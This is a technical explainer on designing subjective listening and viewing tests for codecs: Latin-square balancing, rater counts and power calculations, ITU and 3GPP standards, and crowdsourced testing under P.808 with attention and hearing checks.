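The drawback of having every rater judge everything is fatigue. A 3GPP specification reproduced in iTecSpec's *Test Methodologies for Immersive Audio Systems* uses this design but limits the test to ten pieces of material, each at most 12 seconds long, with no more than four codec settings per piece.

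For IVAS, 3GPP chose a compromise in which every listener judges every condition but hears only some of the material. Thirty listeners form six panels of five. Each of the six talkers, or categories of sound, supplies six samples, one for each panel. Each listener hears all 36 conditions once per talker or category, which makes 216 trials (one presentation and its rating). Each condition receives 30 × 6 = 180 ratings across 36 different samples rather than six, so a sample that happens to suit one codec has less influence.

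How the experimenter distributes the samples also determines which comparisons will be most precise. ETSI describes this problem in its report on EVS, the mobile speech codec that preceded IVAS. The planners balanced the samples between EVS and the codecs whose quality it was required to match, so the analysts could use a sensitive paired test. The planners could not also balance the samples for a further set of desired improvements without upsetting the first balance, so the analysts had to treat those ratings as unpaired. It helps to list the important comparisons before making the playlists.

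Experimenters can also introduce bias, especially when they developed one of the codecs. Thirteen companies entered the first round for EVS. Each codec went through 12 experiments twice, once in the developer's own laboratory and once in a laboratory drawn at random from the other 12. A separate company processed all the recordings, and the tests were blind.

### The order of the stimuli

If all raters hear the stimuli in the same order, the experimenter can't tell whether the order or the impairments caused the ratings (ITU, 2014). Order can affect ratings because raters get used to the scale and later grow tired, and because a fair codec can seem better right after a bad one.

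Giving each rater a different random order spreads these effects over the conditions, though chance can spread them unevenly. In a session of 48 trials with four trials per codec, any one codec has about an 11% chance of having all four of its trials in the same half. This hardly matters when each of 30 raters has a separate order, but it matters more when a whole panel listens together and shares one order.

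Randomised blocks prevent such clustering. The experimenter divides the session into blocks that each contain every condition equally often, and shuffles the order only within blocks. Tiredness near the end then affects all conditions about equally. 3GPP takes this approach from ITU's *Practical procedures for subjective testing* (2011), a handbook that also covers Latin squares.

In a Latin square, each condition occurs once in every row and once in every column. Here is one for four conditions and four groups of raters:

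| Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each condition takes each position once, so an advantage from coming first or last cancels out. In this square, each condition also follows every other condition exactly once. The simpler square ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC puts B straight after A in three of its four rows, so if A is terrible, B may benefit every time.

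3GPP varies loudness in the same way. It sets the input to one of three levels, 10 decibels apart, with two samples from each talker at each level. Without this balance, a codec that works badly with quiet speech might seem to work badly with a particular talker.

Some experimenters play a few stimuli twice to see how consistent each rater is. The repeats lengthen the session, and a rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which makes the ratings look more reliable than they are.

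### Room, loudness and viewing distance

With loudspeakers, the shape and acoustics of the room can considerably change what people hear, which is the reason ITU (2019) gives for specifying listening conditions closely. Headphones remove most of this effect but do not block all of the room's noise. 3GPP uses headphones for all its P.800 tests of IVAS and still requires a very quiet room, with background noise below the standard curve NR-25.

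ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), the standard for barely audible faults, warns that using its rigorous procedure on obvious faults wastes time and may give less reliable results than a simpler test.

People often prefer the louder of two similar recordings, so laboratories set all conditions to the same level unless loudness is the subject of the test. They commonly play speech at about 79 decibels of sound pressure through a telephone handset, and at about 73 through headphones, because speech seems louder when heard with both ears. Stereo and spatial sound complicate the adjustment because several channels contribute to the loudness. ITU (2023) covers this in Supplement 29, a collection of examples for P.800.

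For video, viewing distance determines which faults people can see. Television engineers often choose the distance at which one pixel covers one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, which is about the finest detail that normal eyesight can resolve. A radian contains about 3,438 arcminutes, so

viewing distance ÷ screen height = 3,438 ÷ number of picture lines

With 1,080 lines, viewers sit 3.2 times the screen height away, which is 2.2 metres for a screen 70 centimetres high. With 2,160 lines, they sit 1.6 times the screen height away, or 1.1 metres for the same screen. From much further back, they could not see the extra detail they are supposed to judge. Experimenters give up most of this control when people take part at home.

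### Raters, instructions and practice

P.800 calls for listeners from the ordinary telephone-using public. They must not have worked on assessing telephone circuits or on related subjects such as speech coding, because specialists notice faults that customers miss. They must not have taken part in any subjective test for at least six months, or in a listening test for at least a year, since recent participants may still have the quality range of the last test in mind. They must also never have heard the test's sentences, because familiar words are easier to understand through noise.

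These rules make recruitment difficult. The IVAS plan assigns one laboratory five P.800 experiments in Danish, each with 30 listeners, so the laboratory needs 150 different people if it runs them all within a year. 3GPP also requires native speakers of the test language. For its MUSHRA tests, it asks instead for 14 experienced listeners, who must hear smaller differences.

Listeners first read written instructions. In the DCR tests that 3GPP (2024) describes, the instructions ask listeners to judge both the sound quality and the apparent position of the voices, and tell them not to discuss their opinions with each other. The rating labels in these tests run from "no impairment" (5) to "very large impairment" (1), whereas P.800's labels describe how annoying a degradation is. A large but pleasant change could therefore receive different scores on the two scales.

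The instructions also tell listeners to expect impairments across the whole scale. This encourages them to use all five points but may lead them to rate the worst sample's impairment "very large" when it is only moderate.

Listeners then complete a practice session with samples that do not recur in the test. Afterwards the experimenter may answer questions about the instructions or the rating procedure, but not about the codecs or their distortions, because a listener who learns that one codec sounds metallic will listen for that sound.

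In its ACR test of IVAS, 3GPP also plays all the samples in full quality after the practice, so that listeners know how good the sound can be. This gives them a common upper limit, but they may give lower scores than listeners who have never heard the originals.

Ratings may still shift at the start of the real session. Fora Soft reports that BT.500 sessions therefore open with a few extra clips, whose ratings the analyst discards.

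3GPP limits a session to two hours per panel. Its DCR tests have 216 trials and its ACR test has 360, with a break after every 120. At the 20 seconds per DCR rating and 12 seconds per ACR rating that NTT measured for video, each test would take 72 minutes, not counting instructions, practice and breaks. In the ACR test, listeners would work for 24 minutes between breaks.

Mistakes at this stage are expensive. 3GPP budgets €18,000 for an outside laboratory to run one DCR test, or about €2.80 for each of its 6,480 ratings. A pilot with a few people can reveal a damaged file or a confusing instruction before the laboratory runs the full test.

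### A worked design

Suppose a company wants to compare eight codecs, A to H, in an ACR test with 32 raters. It adds four reference conditions: the original and the MNRU at 10, 20 and 30 decibels. Two women and two men each record five two-sentence samples, four for the test and one for practice.

Each rater hears all 12 conditions with all four talkers, which makes 12 × 4 = 48 trials. The 32 raters give 32 × 48 = 1,536 ratings in total, or 128 per condition.

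If everyone heard only one sample from each talker, they would hear it 12 times. The company instead divides the raters into four panels of eight and assigns each talker's samples with a Latin square:

| Panel | Codecs A, B, C | Codecs D, E, F | Codecs G, H and the original | MNRU at 10, 20, 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
| 2 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 1 |
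| 3 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
| 4 | Sample 4 | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |

Now each rater hears a given sample only three times, and the panels together cover every combination of condition and sample. There are 12 × 4 × 4 = 192 processed recordings, and each receives eight ratings. Every rater hears codecs A and B with the same sentences, but A and D with different ones. If comparing A and D matters most, the company should put them in the same column.

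The 48 trials form four blocks of 12. Each block contains every condition once and every talker three times, in an order that differs from rater to rater.

At 12 seconds per trial, the ratings take just under ten minutes. Twelve practice trials add two and a half minutes, and instructions and questions take perhaps five minutes, so a session lasts about 17 minutes.

This leaves time for more material. If every rater heard all four samples from each talker, the test would have 192 trials per person and last 38 minutes, plus practice and a break. It would produce 6,144 ratings, but four ratings from one person provide less information than one rating from each of four people.

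The company could instead double the number of talkers, which would take only 19 minutes of rating. With four talkers, a one-point drop on one unusual voice lowers a codec's MOS by 0.25. That is more than the differences of 0.15 to 0.2 that ETSI describes as typically too small to be statistically significant in its EVS tests. With eight talkers, the same voice would lower the MOS by only about 0.13.

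## Deciding how many raters are needed

Whether 32 raters are enough for the company that wants to compare eight codecs depends on how much the raters disagree, how small a difference the company wants to detect and how many pairs of codecs it plans to compare.

### The uncertainty of a mean

If the company repeated its test with 32 other people, each codec's MOS would come out slightly different. The standard error estimates how much a MOS typically varies between such repetitions:

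standard error = s / √N

Here s is the standard deviation of the ratings and N is the number of raters. Because of the square root, an experimenter needs four times as many raters to halve the standard error.

The 95% confidence interval is

MOS ± t × s / √N

If many experimenters ran the same test with new raters and each calculated this interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the whole population's mean rating. For large groups, the multiplier t is close to 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For small groups, t has to be larger, because a few raters may agree unusually well by chance, which makes s too low.

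With a standard deviation of 0.8, which is typical of five-point ratings, the intervals are:

| Raters | t | Interval with t | Interval with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.57 | ±0.84 | ±0.64 |
| 15 | 2.14 | ±0.44 | ±0.40 |
| 24 | 2.07 | ±0.34 | ±0.32 |
| 35 | 2.03 | ±0.27 | ±0.27 |
| 96 | 1.99 | ±0.16 | ±0.16 |

To calculate a 95% confidence interval, BT.500, the ITU's television standard, uses a multiplier of 1.96 for groups of any size. P.910, the video standard, takes the multiplier from the t distribution, according to Fora Soft. The choice hardly matters with 24 raters, but with six, using 1.96 makes the interval about a quarter too narrow.

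The interval accounts only for chance differences in who took part. It would be just as narrow if all the raters had misunderstood the question or if the clips happened to suit one codec.

### Why ratings scatter most in the middle

The standard deviation depends on the MOS. A clip can average 4.8 only if nearly everyone gives it a 5, so the scores can't vary much. A clip that averages 3 may have received a 3 from everyone, or a mixture of all five scores.

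The variance of the ratings, which is the square of their standard deviation, cannot exceed (MOS − 1)(5 − MOS). Every rating u lies between 1 and 5, so the product (u − 1)(5 − u) is never negative. Its average over all raters, which equals (MOS − 1)(5 − MOS) minus the variance, is therefore never negative either. The limit is 4 at a MOS of 3 and falls to zero at both ends of the scale. The variance reaches this limit only if every rater chooses either 1 or 5.

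Hoßfeld and colleagues proposed in 2011 that real ratings have a roughly constant share of this maximum variance:

variance = a × (MOS − 1)(5 − MOS)

They called this the SOS hypothesis, where SOS stands for the standard deviation of opinion scores. The number a lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the kind of test. If a is 0.16, the formula predicts these values:

| MOS | Standard deviation | Interval with 24 raters |
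|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | ±0.34 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.69 | ±0.29 |
| 1.5 or 4.5 | 0.53 | ±0.22 |

The formula helps with planning. Suppose a pilot test with good clips produces a MOS of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The maximum variance at 4.2 is 3.2 × 0.8 = 2.56, so a is 0.36 / 2.56 = 0.14. For clips with a MOS of 3, the experimenter should expect a standard deviation of 0.75. Using 0.6 for the whole test would give too few raters, because the number needed grows with the square of the standard deviation.

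The hypothesis describes the average pattern, but individual clips can deviate from it. If half the raters love a synthetic voice and half hate it, their ratings will vary far more than the formula predicts.

Near the ends of the scale, the usual interval can also include impossible values. If three people give a clip a 4 and three give it a 5, the MOS is 4.5 and the interval runs from 3.9 to 5.1.

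### Planning to detect a difference

Most experimenters want to know whether one system is better than another, which requires a different calculation. If the same people rate codecs A and B, the analyst subtracts each person's rating of B from their rating of A and tests whether the mean difference could be due to chance.

Subtracting one of a rater's scores from another cancels the rater's bias, or general tendency to score high or low, but the random variation in the two scores adds up. *Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)* (Pérez, Janowski and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier data in which rater bias had a standard deviation of 0.34. If ratings have a total standard deviation of 0.8, the variance without bias is 0.8² − 0.34² ≈ 0.52. The difference between two ratings has twice this variance, so its standard deviation is about 1.0.

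With 16 raters, the mean difference would have to be at least about 1.96 × 1.0 / √16 = 0.5 to be significant at the usual 5% level. But if codec A is truly 0.5 points better, about half of such tests will produce a smaller difference and miss the improvement. The test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, is then only 50%.

Experimenters usually aim for a power of 80%. The number of raters they need is approximately

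N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s_d / D)²

where s_d is the standard deviation of the paired differences and D is the difference they want to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 raises the power from 50% to 80%. For a difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0, N is 31.4, or 32 raters. Detecting a difference of 0.25 would take 126.

If separate groups rated the two codecs, the raters' generosity would no longer cancel out. Each group would need 41 people, or 82 in total.

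Comparing many systems raises the number of raters needed again. Ten systems form 45 pairs. Even if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two significant differences on average (45 × 0.05 = 2.25). The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each pair is tested at the 0.11% level. This raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.26, and the number of raters needed to detect a difference of half a point from 32 to 68.

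Both figures are slightly too low, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. A calculation with the t distribution gives 34 and 73.

An experimenter who tests only the comparisons that matter needs fewer raters. A company that only wants to compare its new codec with nine competitors makes nine comparisons instead of 45 and needs about 53 raters. It must choose these comparisons before seeing the ratings, because picking the most promising pairs afterwards would raise the number of false alarms again.

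Brunnström and Barkowsky (2018) apply this method to video tests in *Statistical quality of experience analysis*. They calculate how many raters a test needs from the expected scatter, the difference to be detected, the number of comparisons and the desired power. They conclude that 15 raters are unlikely to be enough and that 24 are more likely to be.

Even 24 raters can detect only large differences when a test involves many comparisons. According to Pérez and colleagues, Brunnström and Barkowsky found that a test with 24 raters and 100 comparisons cannot reliably detect differences smaller than a full point. Detecting a half-point difference takes about 80 raters. Fifteen clips produce 105 pairs, so many ordinary tests involve about this many comparisons if the analyst compares every pair of clips.

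Robitza's *Number of Subjects Calculator* is an online tool based on this method. Its suggested standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.0 describes how ratings vary between people, but a paired test requires the standard deviation of the differences. Entering 0.8 when the differences have a standard deviation of 1.0 would reduce the calculated number of raters by about a third.

### The evidence behind the usual minimums

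Many experimenters skip this calculation and use a minimum from a standard. The minimums of 24 and 35 raters in several video standards come from *The Influence of Subjects and Environment on Audiovisual Subjective Tests* (Pinson, Janowski and colleagues, 2012), which reports the six-laboratory experiment that found close agreement between countries. The laboratories collected ACR ratings of 60 clips in ten settings, with 9 to 34 raters in each. Six settings were laboratories or other quiet rooms, and the rest were two cafeterias, a patio and a hallway.

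The number of raters mattered more than the setting. MOSs from the group of nine correlated with those from the other groups at 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 among the six groups with at least 24 raters. When the researchers drew smaller groups at random from these six, groups of 24 agreed with each other more consistently than groups of 15.

These correlations are so high partly because the clips ranged from terrible to excellent, with MOSs from 1.05 to 4.58. When the researchers kept only clips whose MOSs were within a 2.5-point range, the correlations fell. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that 24 raters can distinguish between a few similar codecs.

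The researchers also counted how many pairs of clips they could tell apart with a significance test. Four of the groups in controlled rooms needed 15 to 19 raters to separate 73% of the pairs. The patio group needed 17, but a group that watched on tablets in a cafeteria needed 25. Overall, 22 raters in a public place did about as well as 15 in a controlled room. When small groups made errors, they usually missed a difference between clips and hardly ever reversed one.

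The recommendation of 35 raters for public places is extrapolated from this result. If 22 raters correspond to 15, about 35 correspond to 24. Pinson and colleagues recommend the same number for tests with a narrow range of quality, although the extrapolation concerned only the setting. For such tests, a power calculation is a better guide because it starts from the difference the experimenter wants to detect.

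Pinson later analysed 60 tests of speech, images and video. According to Pérez and colleagues' summary, a well-run ACR test can resolve differences of about 0.5 points with 24 raters, 0.7 with 15, 1.1 with nine and 1.5 with six. Brunnström and Barkowsky's figure for 24 raters was twice as large, at one point, mainly because they corrected for 100 comparisons. Without that correction, and with a standard deviation of 1.0 for the differences, 24 raters would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 points.

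*Are we using enough listeners?* (Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter, 2015) reanalysed the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a competition between text-to-speech systems. The eleven entries, which included recordings of natural speech, formed 55 possible pairs. The listeners were 50 paid native speakers in soundproof booths and, online, 92 volunteers and 52 speech experts. Each listener rated the naturalness of nearly every entry five times, with different sentences.

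The researchers repeatedly drew smaller groups from these listeners and compared each group's ranking with the ranking from all listeners. With 30 paid listeners, the rank correlation was above 0.98. The remaining differences were mostly swaps within two pairs of systems, so more listeners would have made little difference. The researchers point out that this comparison is somewhat too favourable because each small group also contributed to the full ranking.

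The kind of listener mattered too. With equal numbers of listeners, the volunteers' ratings showed the fewest significant differences in naturalness. The experts' ratings showed many, but their ranking of the voices by similarity to the original speaker agreed least with the overall ranking.

Wester and colleagues recommend at least 30 listeners and 150 ratings for each system's MOS, or about five ratings per listener. These figures apply to paid listeners in controlled conditions, and online tests need more. Few researchers met this standard at the time. Of 22 MOS studies of synthetic speech at the 2014 Interspeech conference, 13 had 20 or fewer listeners, and eight of those had ten or fewer.

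The video standards set these minimums:

| Standard | Minimum number of raters |
|---|---|
| BT.500 (2023) | 15, unless the method requires otherwise; with fewer, the experimenter should call the study "informal" |
| P.913 (2014, since deleted) | 24 in a controlled room; 35 in a public place or for a narrow range of quality; 15 for SAMVIQ and MUSHRA |
| P.910 (2023), as reported by Fora Soft | 24 in a controlled room; 35 elsewhere; 15 for pilot studies only |

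Pinson and Janowski (2014) confirm in *A New Subjective Audiovisual & Video Quality Testing Recommendation* that the figures of 24 and 35 in P.913 came from the 2012 experiment.

Accounts of P.910 disagree about the minimum number of raters. One Fora Soft page cites clause 10.1 for the figures in the table, but another of its pages gives the minimum as 15. The second page also claims that 35 raters in a public place equal 15 in a laboratory, whereas the experiment found that 22 were enough. The higher minimum is more plausible, because the 2023 edition absorbed P.913, which already required 24. The July 2026 edition may have changed the figures again, so anyone claiming compliance should check the clause itself.

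According to Fora Soft, P.910's minimum applies only to the raters who remain after screening. If an experimenter recruits 27 people and expects to exclude one in ten, 24 should remain.

### More people or more ratings

Recruiting is slow, so it is tempting to ask fewer people to rate everything several times. Repetition reduces the random scatter in each person's ratings but not their bias. If N people each rate a clip R times, the standard error of its MOS is

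√(b² / N + e² / (N × R))

where b is the standard deviation of rater bias and e is that of the remaining scatter. With b = 0.34 and e = 0.72, 24 ratings of one clip give these standard errors:

| Raters | Ratings per person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.22 |

With four raters, the standard error cannot fall below 0.34 / √4 = 0.17, however many times they repeat the test. Treating their 24 ratings as if they came from 24 people makes the confidence interval too narrow.

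The formula also assumes that the scatter in each rating is independent, but people remember clips and settle into opinions. To test this, Pérez and colleagues asked 27 people, mostly laboratory staff, to rate each of 110 four-second videos ten times, preferably on different days, and 20 finished. From the third round on, everyone repeated at least half of their previous ratings. After four or five rounds, a person's average stopped getting closer to the group's MOS.

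Even so, a few people who rated each video several times did surprisingly well. The researchers checked how often such small groups reached the same conclusions about pairs of videos as two laboratories that had already tested the same material. Four people who rated everything four times performed about as well as a conventional test with 15 raters, and six people who rated everything five times matched a test with 24. These designs take 16 and 30 ratings per video, so they reduce the number of people to recruit but not the total rating time.

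Having a few people rate the videos repeatedly works for ranking because each person's bias affects all the videos in roughly the same way and largely cancels out when the analyst compares them. The MOS values are less reliable. With four people and four repetitions, typically 85% of the videos scored within half a point of the MOS from the rest of the group. In the least accurate 5% of random selections of four people, at most 68% did.

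Pérez and colleagues tried to correct the bias by adding ten sports videos with known scores. If a group rated these too high, the analyst could lower all its scores by the same amount. The correction made the results worse. On average, the sports videos scored 0.35 points higher than in their original test, but the other videos, which showed the Everglades, scored 0.09 points lower. The added videos may also have changed how people rated the rest.

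The researchers therefore recommend the method for pilot studies and quick checks of new technology, and say that it cannot replace a full test. ITU included it in the 2023 edition of P.910 as the "few observers with repetitions" protocol. A development team could use it to drop the two worst of six settings before paying for a full test. The team should not use it to claim that its codec has a MOS of 4.2, especially if the raters are colleagues who dislike the same faults.

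Rating several different clips of each codec is more useful than rating one clip repeatedly, because the average then covers more material. In the company's test, each of the 32 raters hears every codec with four talkers. If the scatter is independent between talkers, averaging over the four talkers halves the standard deviation of the paired differences to about 0.5. After correcting for all 28 pairs among the eight codecs, the company would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 points.

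This calculation treats the four voices as fixed, so it does not show how the codecs would perform with other talkers.

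## Running the test by crowdsourcing

The company that wants to compare eight codecs could crowdsource its test instead of inviting people to a laboratory. It would post short paid tasks on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific, and people would complete them at home on their own devices. ITU-T's standard for crowdsourced speech tests is P.808, *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021). Its first edition, from 2018, covered ACR, and the current one adds DCR, CCR and ratings of speech in noise.

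### What changes at home

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the headphones, sets the loudness and can answer questions. Crowdsourced participants may listen at home through a laptop's loudspeakers with the television on, and nobody notices if they misunderstand the instructions. Asking them about their hearing is not enough, because many people with mild or even moderate hearing loss don't know they have it, according to ITU-T's *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* (2018).

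Online tasks also have to be short, normally a few minutes, and raters can leave after any of them. Many therefore rate only part of the material, so differences in how generously they score no longer cancel out when conditions are compared. To reduce this problem, ITU-T recommends giving each rater a balanced subset of the material or paying a bonus to those who complete at least half of it. It also recommends collecting more ratings per stimulus than in a laboratory test.

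The company's 192 recordings would make 16 tasks of 12 recordings each. Eight ratings per recording would take 128 completed tasks. If each person did only one task, the company would need 128 raters instead of 32.

On the other hand, people rarely make calls from a soundproof booth, so ratings from home may represent everyday use better. Naderi, Zequeira Jiménez and colleagues (2020) caution in *Towards speech quality assessment using a crowdsourcing approach* that too little is known about telephone users, their devices and their surroundings to prove this.

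### The checks in order

P.808 divides a test into a qualification job, a training job and a rating job. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, describe a free toolkit that runs such tests on MTurk. The table shows typical checks, with the consequences that the toolkit attaches to them:

| Check | What the rater does | Failure | Consequence |
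|---|---|---|---|
| Language and hearing | Answers questions about language skills and types digits heard in noise | Unsuitable answers or too many wrong digits | Pay for the time, but no further tasks |
| Headphones | Adds up digits that alternate between the ears | Wrong sum | Rejected submission |
| Surroundings | Picks the better recording in each of four similar pairs | Wrong choices | Pay, but the analyst discards the ratings |
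| Trapping question | Hears a request to choose a particular label | Any other label | Rejected submission |
| Gold question | Rates a clip of known quality | Wrong rating | Pay, but the analyst discards the ratings |
| Rating pattern | Rates the clips as usual | Hardly any variation | Pay, but the analyst discards the ratings |

A worker normally receives no pay for a rejected submission, and the platform offers the task to someone else. The toolkit therefore withholds payment from workers who ignored instructions, but not from those whose only problem was a noisy room.

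**Qualification.** The experimenter first admits only people with a good record on the platform, such as approval of at least 98% of their earlier tasks. The experimenter then invites a random selection of those who pass the language and hearing checks. ITU-T suggests inviting three to five times as many people as are needed to rate each stimulus.

Hearing tests can exclude many applicants. In the MTurk test that Naderi and colleagues describe, 327 people listened to five recordings of three spoken digits in noise about 13 times as powerful as the speech. The test excluded 133 of them, or 41%.

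Another of their tests, on the platform Clickworker, played noise at different frequencies and levels and asked people whether they heard anything. The researchers excluded nobody based on their answers, because people could claim to hear a sound they had missed, or miss it only because their volume was low. A test that requires people to type the right digits is harder to fake. The Clickworker test did check language skills properly, by having people listen to three German passages and choose the correct one of three statements about each.

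Raters set the volume to a comfortable level using a sample recording, then leave it unchanged. One headphone check plays different digits to each ear, so someone who hears only one side misses some of them. Another version uses Huggins pitch, a faint tone that people hear only when each ear receives a slightly different noise signal. *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026) describes a Prolific test in which raters had to pass this check again every hour.

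To check for noise in the rater's surroundings, P.808 allows the experimenter to measure it through the rater's microphone, ask the rater about it, or have the rater compare pairs of recordings. In the MTurk test, the two recordings in each pair differed by 0.6 MOS, which people with normal hearing could detect in a quiet room. This check removed 106 of 1,160 submissions. Wrong answers to the headphone or trapping questions removed another 12.

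Honest raters can also fail the checks. On a third platform, Microworkers, 141 of 197 raters at first seemed to have failed the attention and headphone checks. Many had typed the digits one after another instead of adding them up. The researchers accepted either answer and excluded 48 raters.

**Training.** Raters practise on a few recordings that cover the whole range of quality, without being told which are the best or worst. The analyst discards these ratings. Raters who return more than an hour after training should ideally repeat it, so that the range is fresh in their minds, though ITU-T accepts up to 24 hours for speech.

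**Rating.** Each task contains about 10 to 15 recordings in random order. The rater's device downloads them all before the first one plays, so that a slow connection does not interrupt the speech. In the tests by Naderi and colleagues, raters had to hear each recording to the end before rating it, but could replay it as often as they liked.

### Gold questions and trapping questions

A trapping question tests whether a rater is paying attention. An ordinary recording begins, and after a few seconds another voice asks the rater to choose a particular rating, such as "poor". A rater who clicks at random will probably fail. The question doesn't detect bad headphones, because an attentive rater wearing them will still pass.

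A gold question looks and sounds like any other question. It contains a clip whose quality is obvious, such as an undamaged original or a badly distorted copy, so the rater has to listen to the clip to answer correctly. The experimenter has to choose the clip carefully to avoid excluding raters who merely disagree about a debatable answer.

The literature does not use "trapping question" and "gold question" consistently. ITU-T treats them as synonyms. In the toolkit's CCR tests, the "trapping question" plays the same reference twice, which makes it a gold question in the sense used here.

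An experiment reported in Deutsche Telekom's *Speech quality assessment in crowdsourcing* (2017) shows that a trapping question can do more than catch careless raters. Through a phone app, 179 people in Germany rated 200 recordings that a laboratory had already tested. The app assigned them to four groups:

| Trapping question | Rejected submissions | Correlation with laboratory | Conditions with overlapping confidence intervals (of 50) |
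|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.886 | 27 |
| Spoken message that stressed careful work and asked for a particular label | 2 | 0.909 | 35 |
| Animal sound to identify straight away | 1 | 0.897 | 30 |
| Animal sounds to recall at the end | 46 | 0.909 | 30 |

The spoken message gave the best results although it led to only two rejections. Removing two submissions could hardly have made such a difference, so the message may have encouraged people to listen more carefully. However, the evidence is weaker than Deutsche Telekom's reported p-value of 0.023 suggests. That value comes from comparing 35 conditions with 27 as if 27 were an exact expected value, whereas an ordinary comparison of the two proportions gives about 0.10. The group without trapping questions also provided fewer ratings, which could have lowered its correlation.

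### How well the toolkit works

To compare the toolkit with a laboratory, Naderi and Cutler used 200 English recordings from an older ITU test. The recordings covered 50 conditions, each a different kind of transmission damage, and laboratory listeners had rated each condition 96 times. The researchers collected about 260 valid ratings per condition on MTurk and repeatedly drew 96 of them at random. On average, the crowd's MOSs correlated with the laboratory's at 0.954. The root-mean-square difference was 0.24 points, or 0.21 after a linear correction.

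They then tested repeatability with recordings from a noise-suppression competition. On five days, a new group of about 89 people rated four noise suppressors and the unprocessed noisy speech. The toolkit accepted 89% of submissions. These are the improvements over the noisy speech in each run:

| System | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
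| Model 2 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Model 3 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Model 4 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Model 1 was always the best and Model 4 always the worst, but Models 2 and 3 swapped ranks. The MOSs correlated at 0.994 between runs, although a high correlation is easy to obtain with only five conditions.

The intraclass correlation coefficient is stricter because it also falls when one run's scores are all higher than another's. It was 0.72 for the MOSs and 0.91 for the improvements. Some groups evidently gave higher scores than others, and subtracting the score of the noisy speech removed most of this difference.

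To see what each check contributed, the researchers calculated scores separately from submissions that passed and failed it. They then compared how consistent each set of scores was across the five runs:

| Check | Consistency of MOS: passed | Failed | Consistency of improvements: passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold question | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Surroundings | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
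| Automatic headset detection | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| All checks together | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The figures are intraclass correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement. The gold question separated reliable from unreliable submissions most clearly. Headset detection made no measurable difference. But it relies on device names read through the browser and found a headset in only 40% of sessions, so many people in the "failed" group may have worn one. Only eight submissions across all five runs failed the trapping question, too few to measure its effect.

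The table probably exaggerates the benefit of the checks. About eight submissions passed for every one that failed overall, so the scores from failed submissions are based on far fewer ratings and would have varied more between runs even if the raters had been equally careful.

The toolkit also speeds up testing. It puts the qualification questions into the first rating task, which made tests four to five times faster than when qualified people were invited separately. Raters who pass the check of their surroundings need not repeat it for 30 minutes. This reduced their working time by 40%, but their surroundings can become noisy after the check.

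### Laboratory and crowd tests on three platforms

Naderi and colleagues had three research teams follow P.808 independently, each on a different platform and with recordings that a commercial laboratory had already tested under P.800:

| | MTurk | Clickworker | Microworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | British English | German | American English |
| Conditions | 48 | 50 | 72 |
| Crowd raters | 68 | 64 | 144 |
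| Ratings per condition: laboratory / crowd | 192 / 217 | 96 / 102 | 128 / 97 |
| Correlation with laboratory | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Typical difference in MOS | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Typical difference after linear correction | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Conditions still more than 0.5 apart | 1 | 6 | 9 |

The MTurk test had the highest correlation but also the largest difference in MOS, because its raters were consistently more generous. The correction for this test was

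laboratory MOS ≈ 0.882 × crowd MOS − 0.050

A crowd MOS of 4.0 therefore corresponded to about 3.5 in the laboratory. The researchers could derive this formula only because they had the laboratory's scores. A company with only crowd ratings would have got the ranking almost right but overestimated the MOSs by about half a point.

After correction, only one condition in the MTurk test still differed by more than half a point. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the test's stricter checks of hearing and surroundings. That is plausible, but the test also had twice as many ratings per condition as the other two, and it used different recordings and a different laboratory.

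The researchers also simulated smaller tests by drawing ratings at random. Accuracy improved little beyond about 100 ratings per condition, and they recommend collecting 60 to 100 valid ones. Getting a 95% confidence interval with a total width below 0.3 required 111 to 115 ratings. The company's plan to collect 128 ratings per codec would meet either target if enough of them pass the checks.

The main attraction of crowdsourcing is its lower cost. Naderi and colleagues estimated that a laboratory test costs about €15,000 and a crowd test €2,550, including staff time but not the cost of building the laboratory or the software. They paid raters about four or five cents per rating on MTurk and Clickworker, and half that on Microworkers.

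### Raters who get around the checks

Researchers have since adapted the approach to video. ITU-T began work on a separate Recommendation, *Subjective evaluation of video and audiovisual quality with the crowdsourcing approach*, but discontinued it. *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (Naderi and Cutler, 2022) provides an open-source version of P.910 for online raters.

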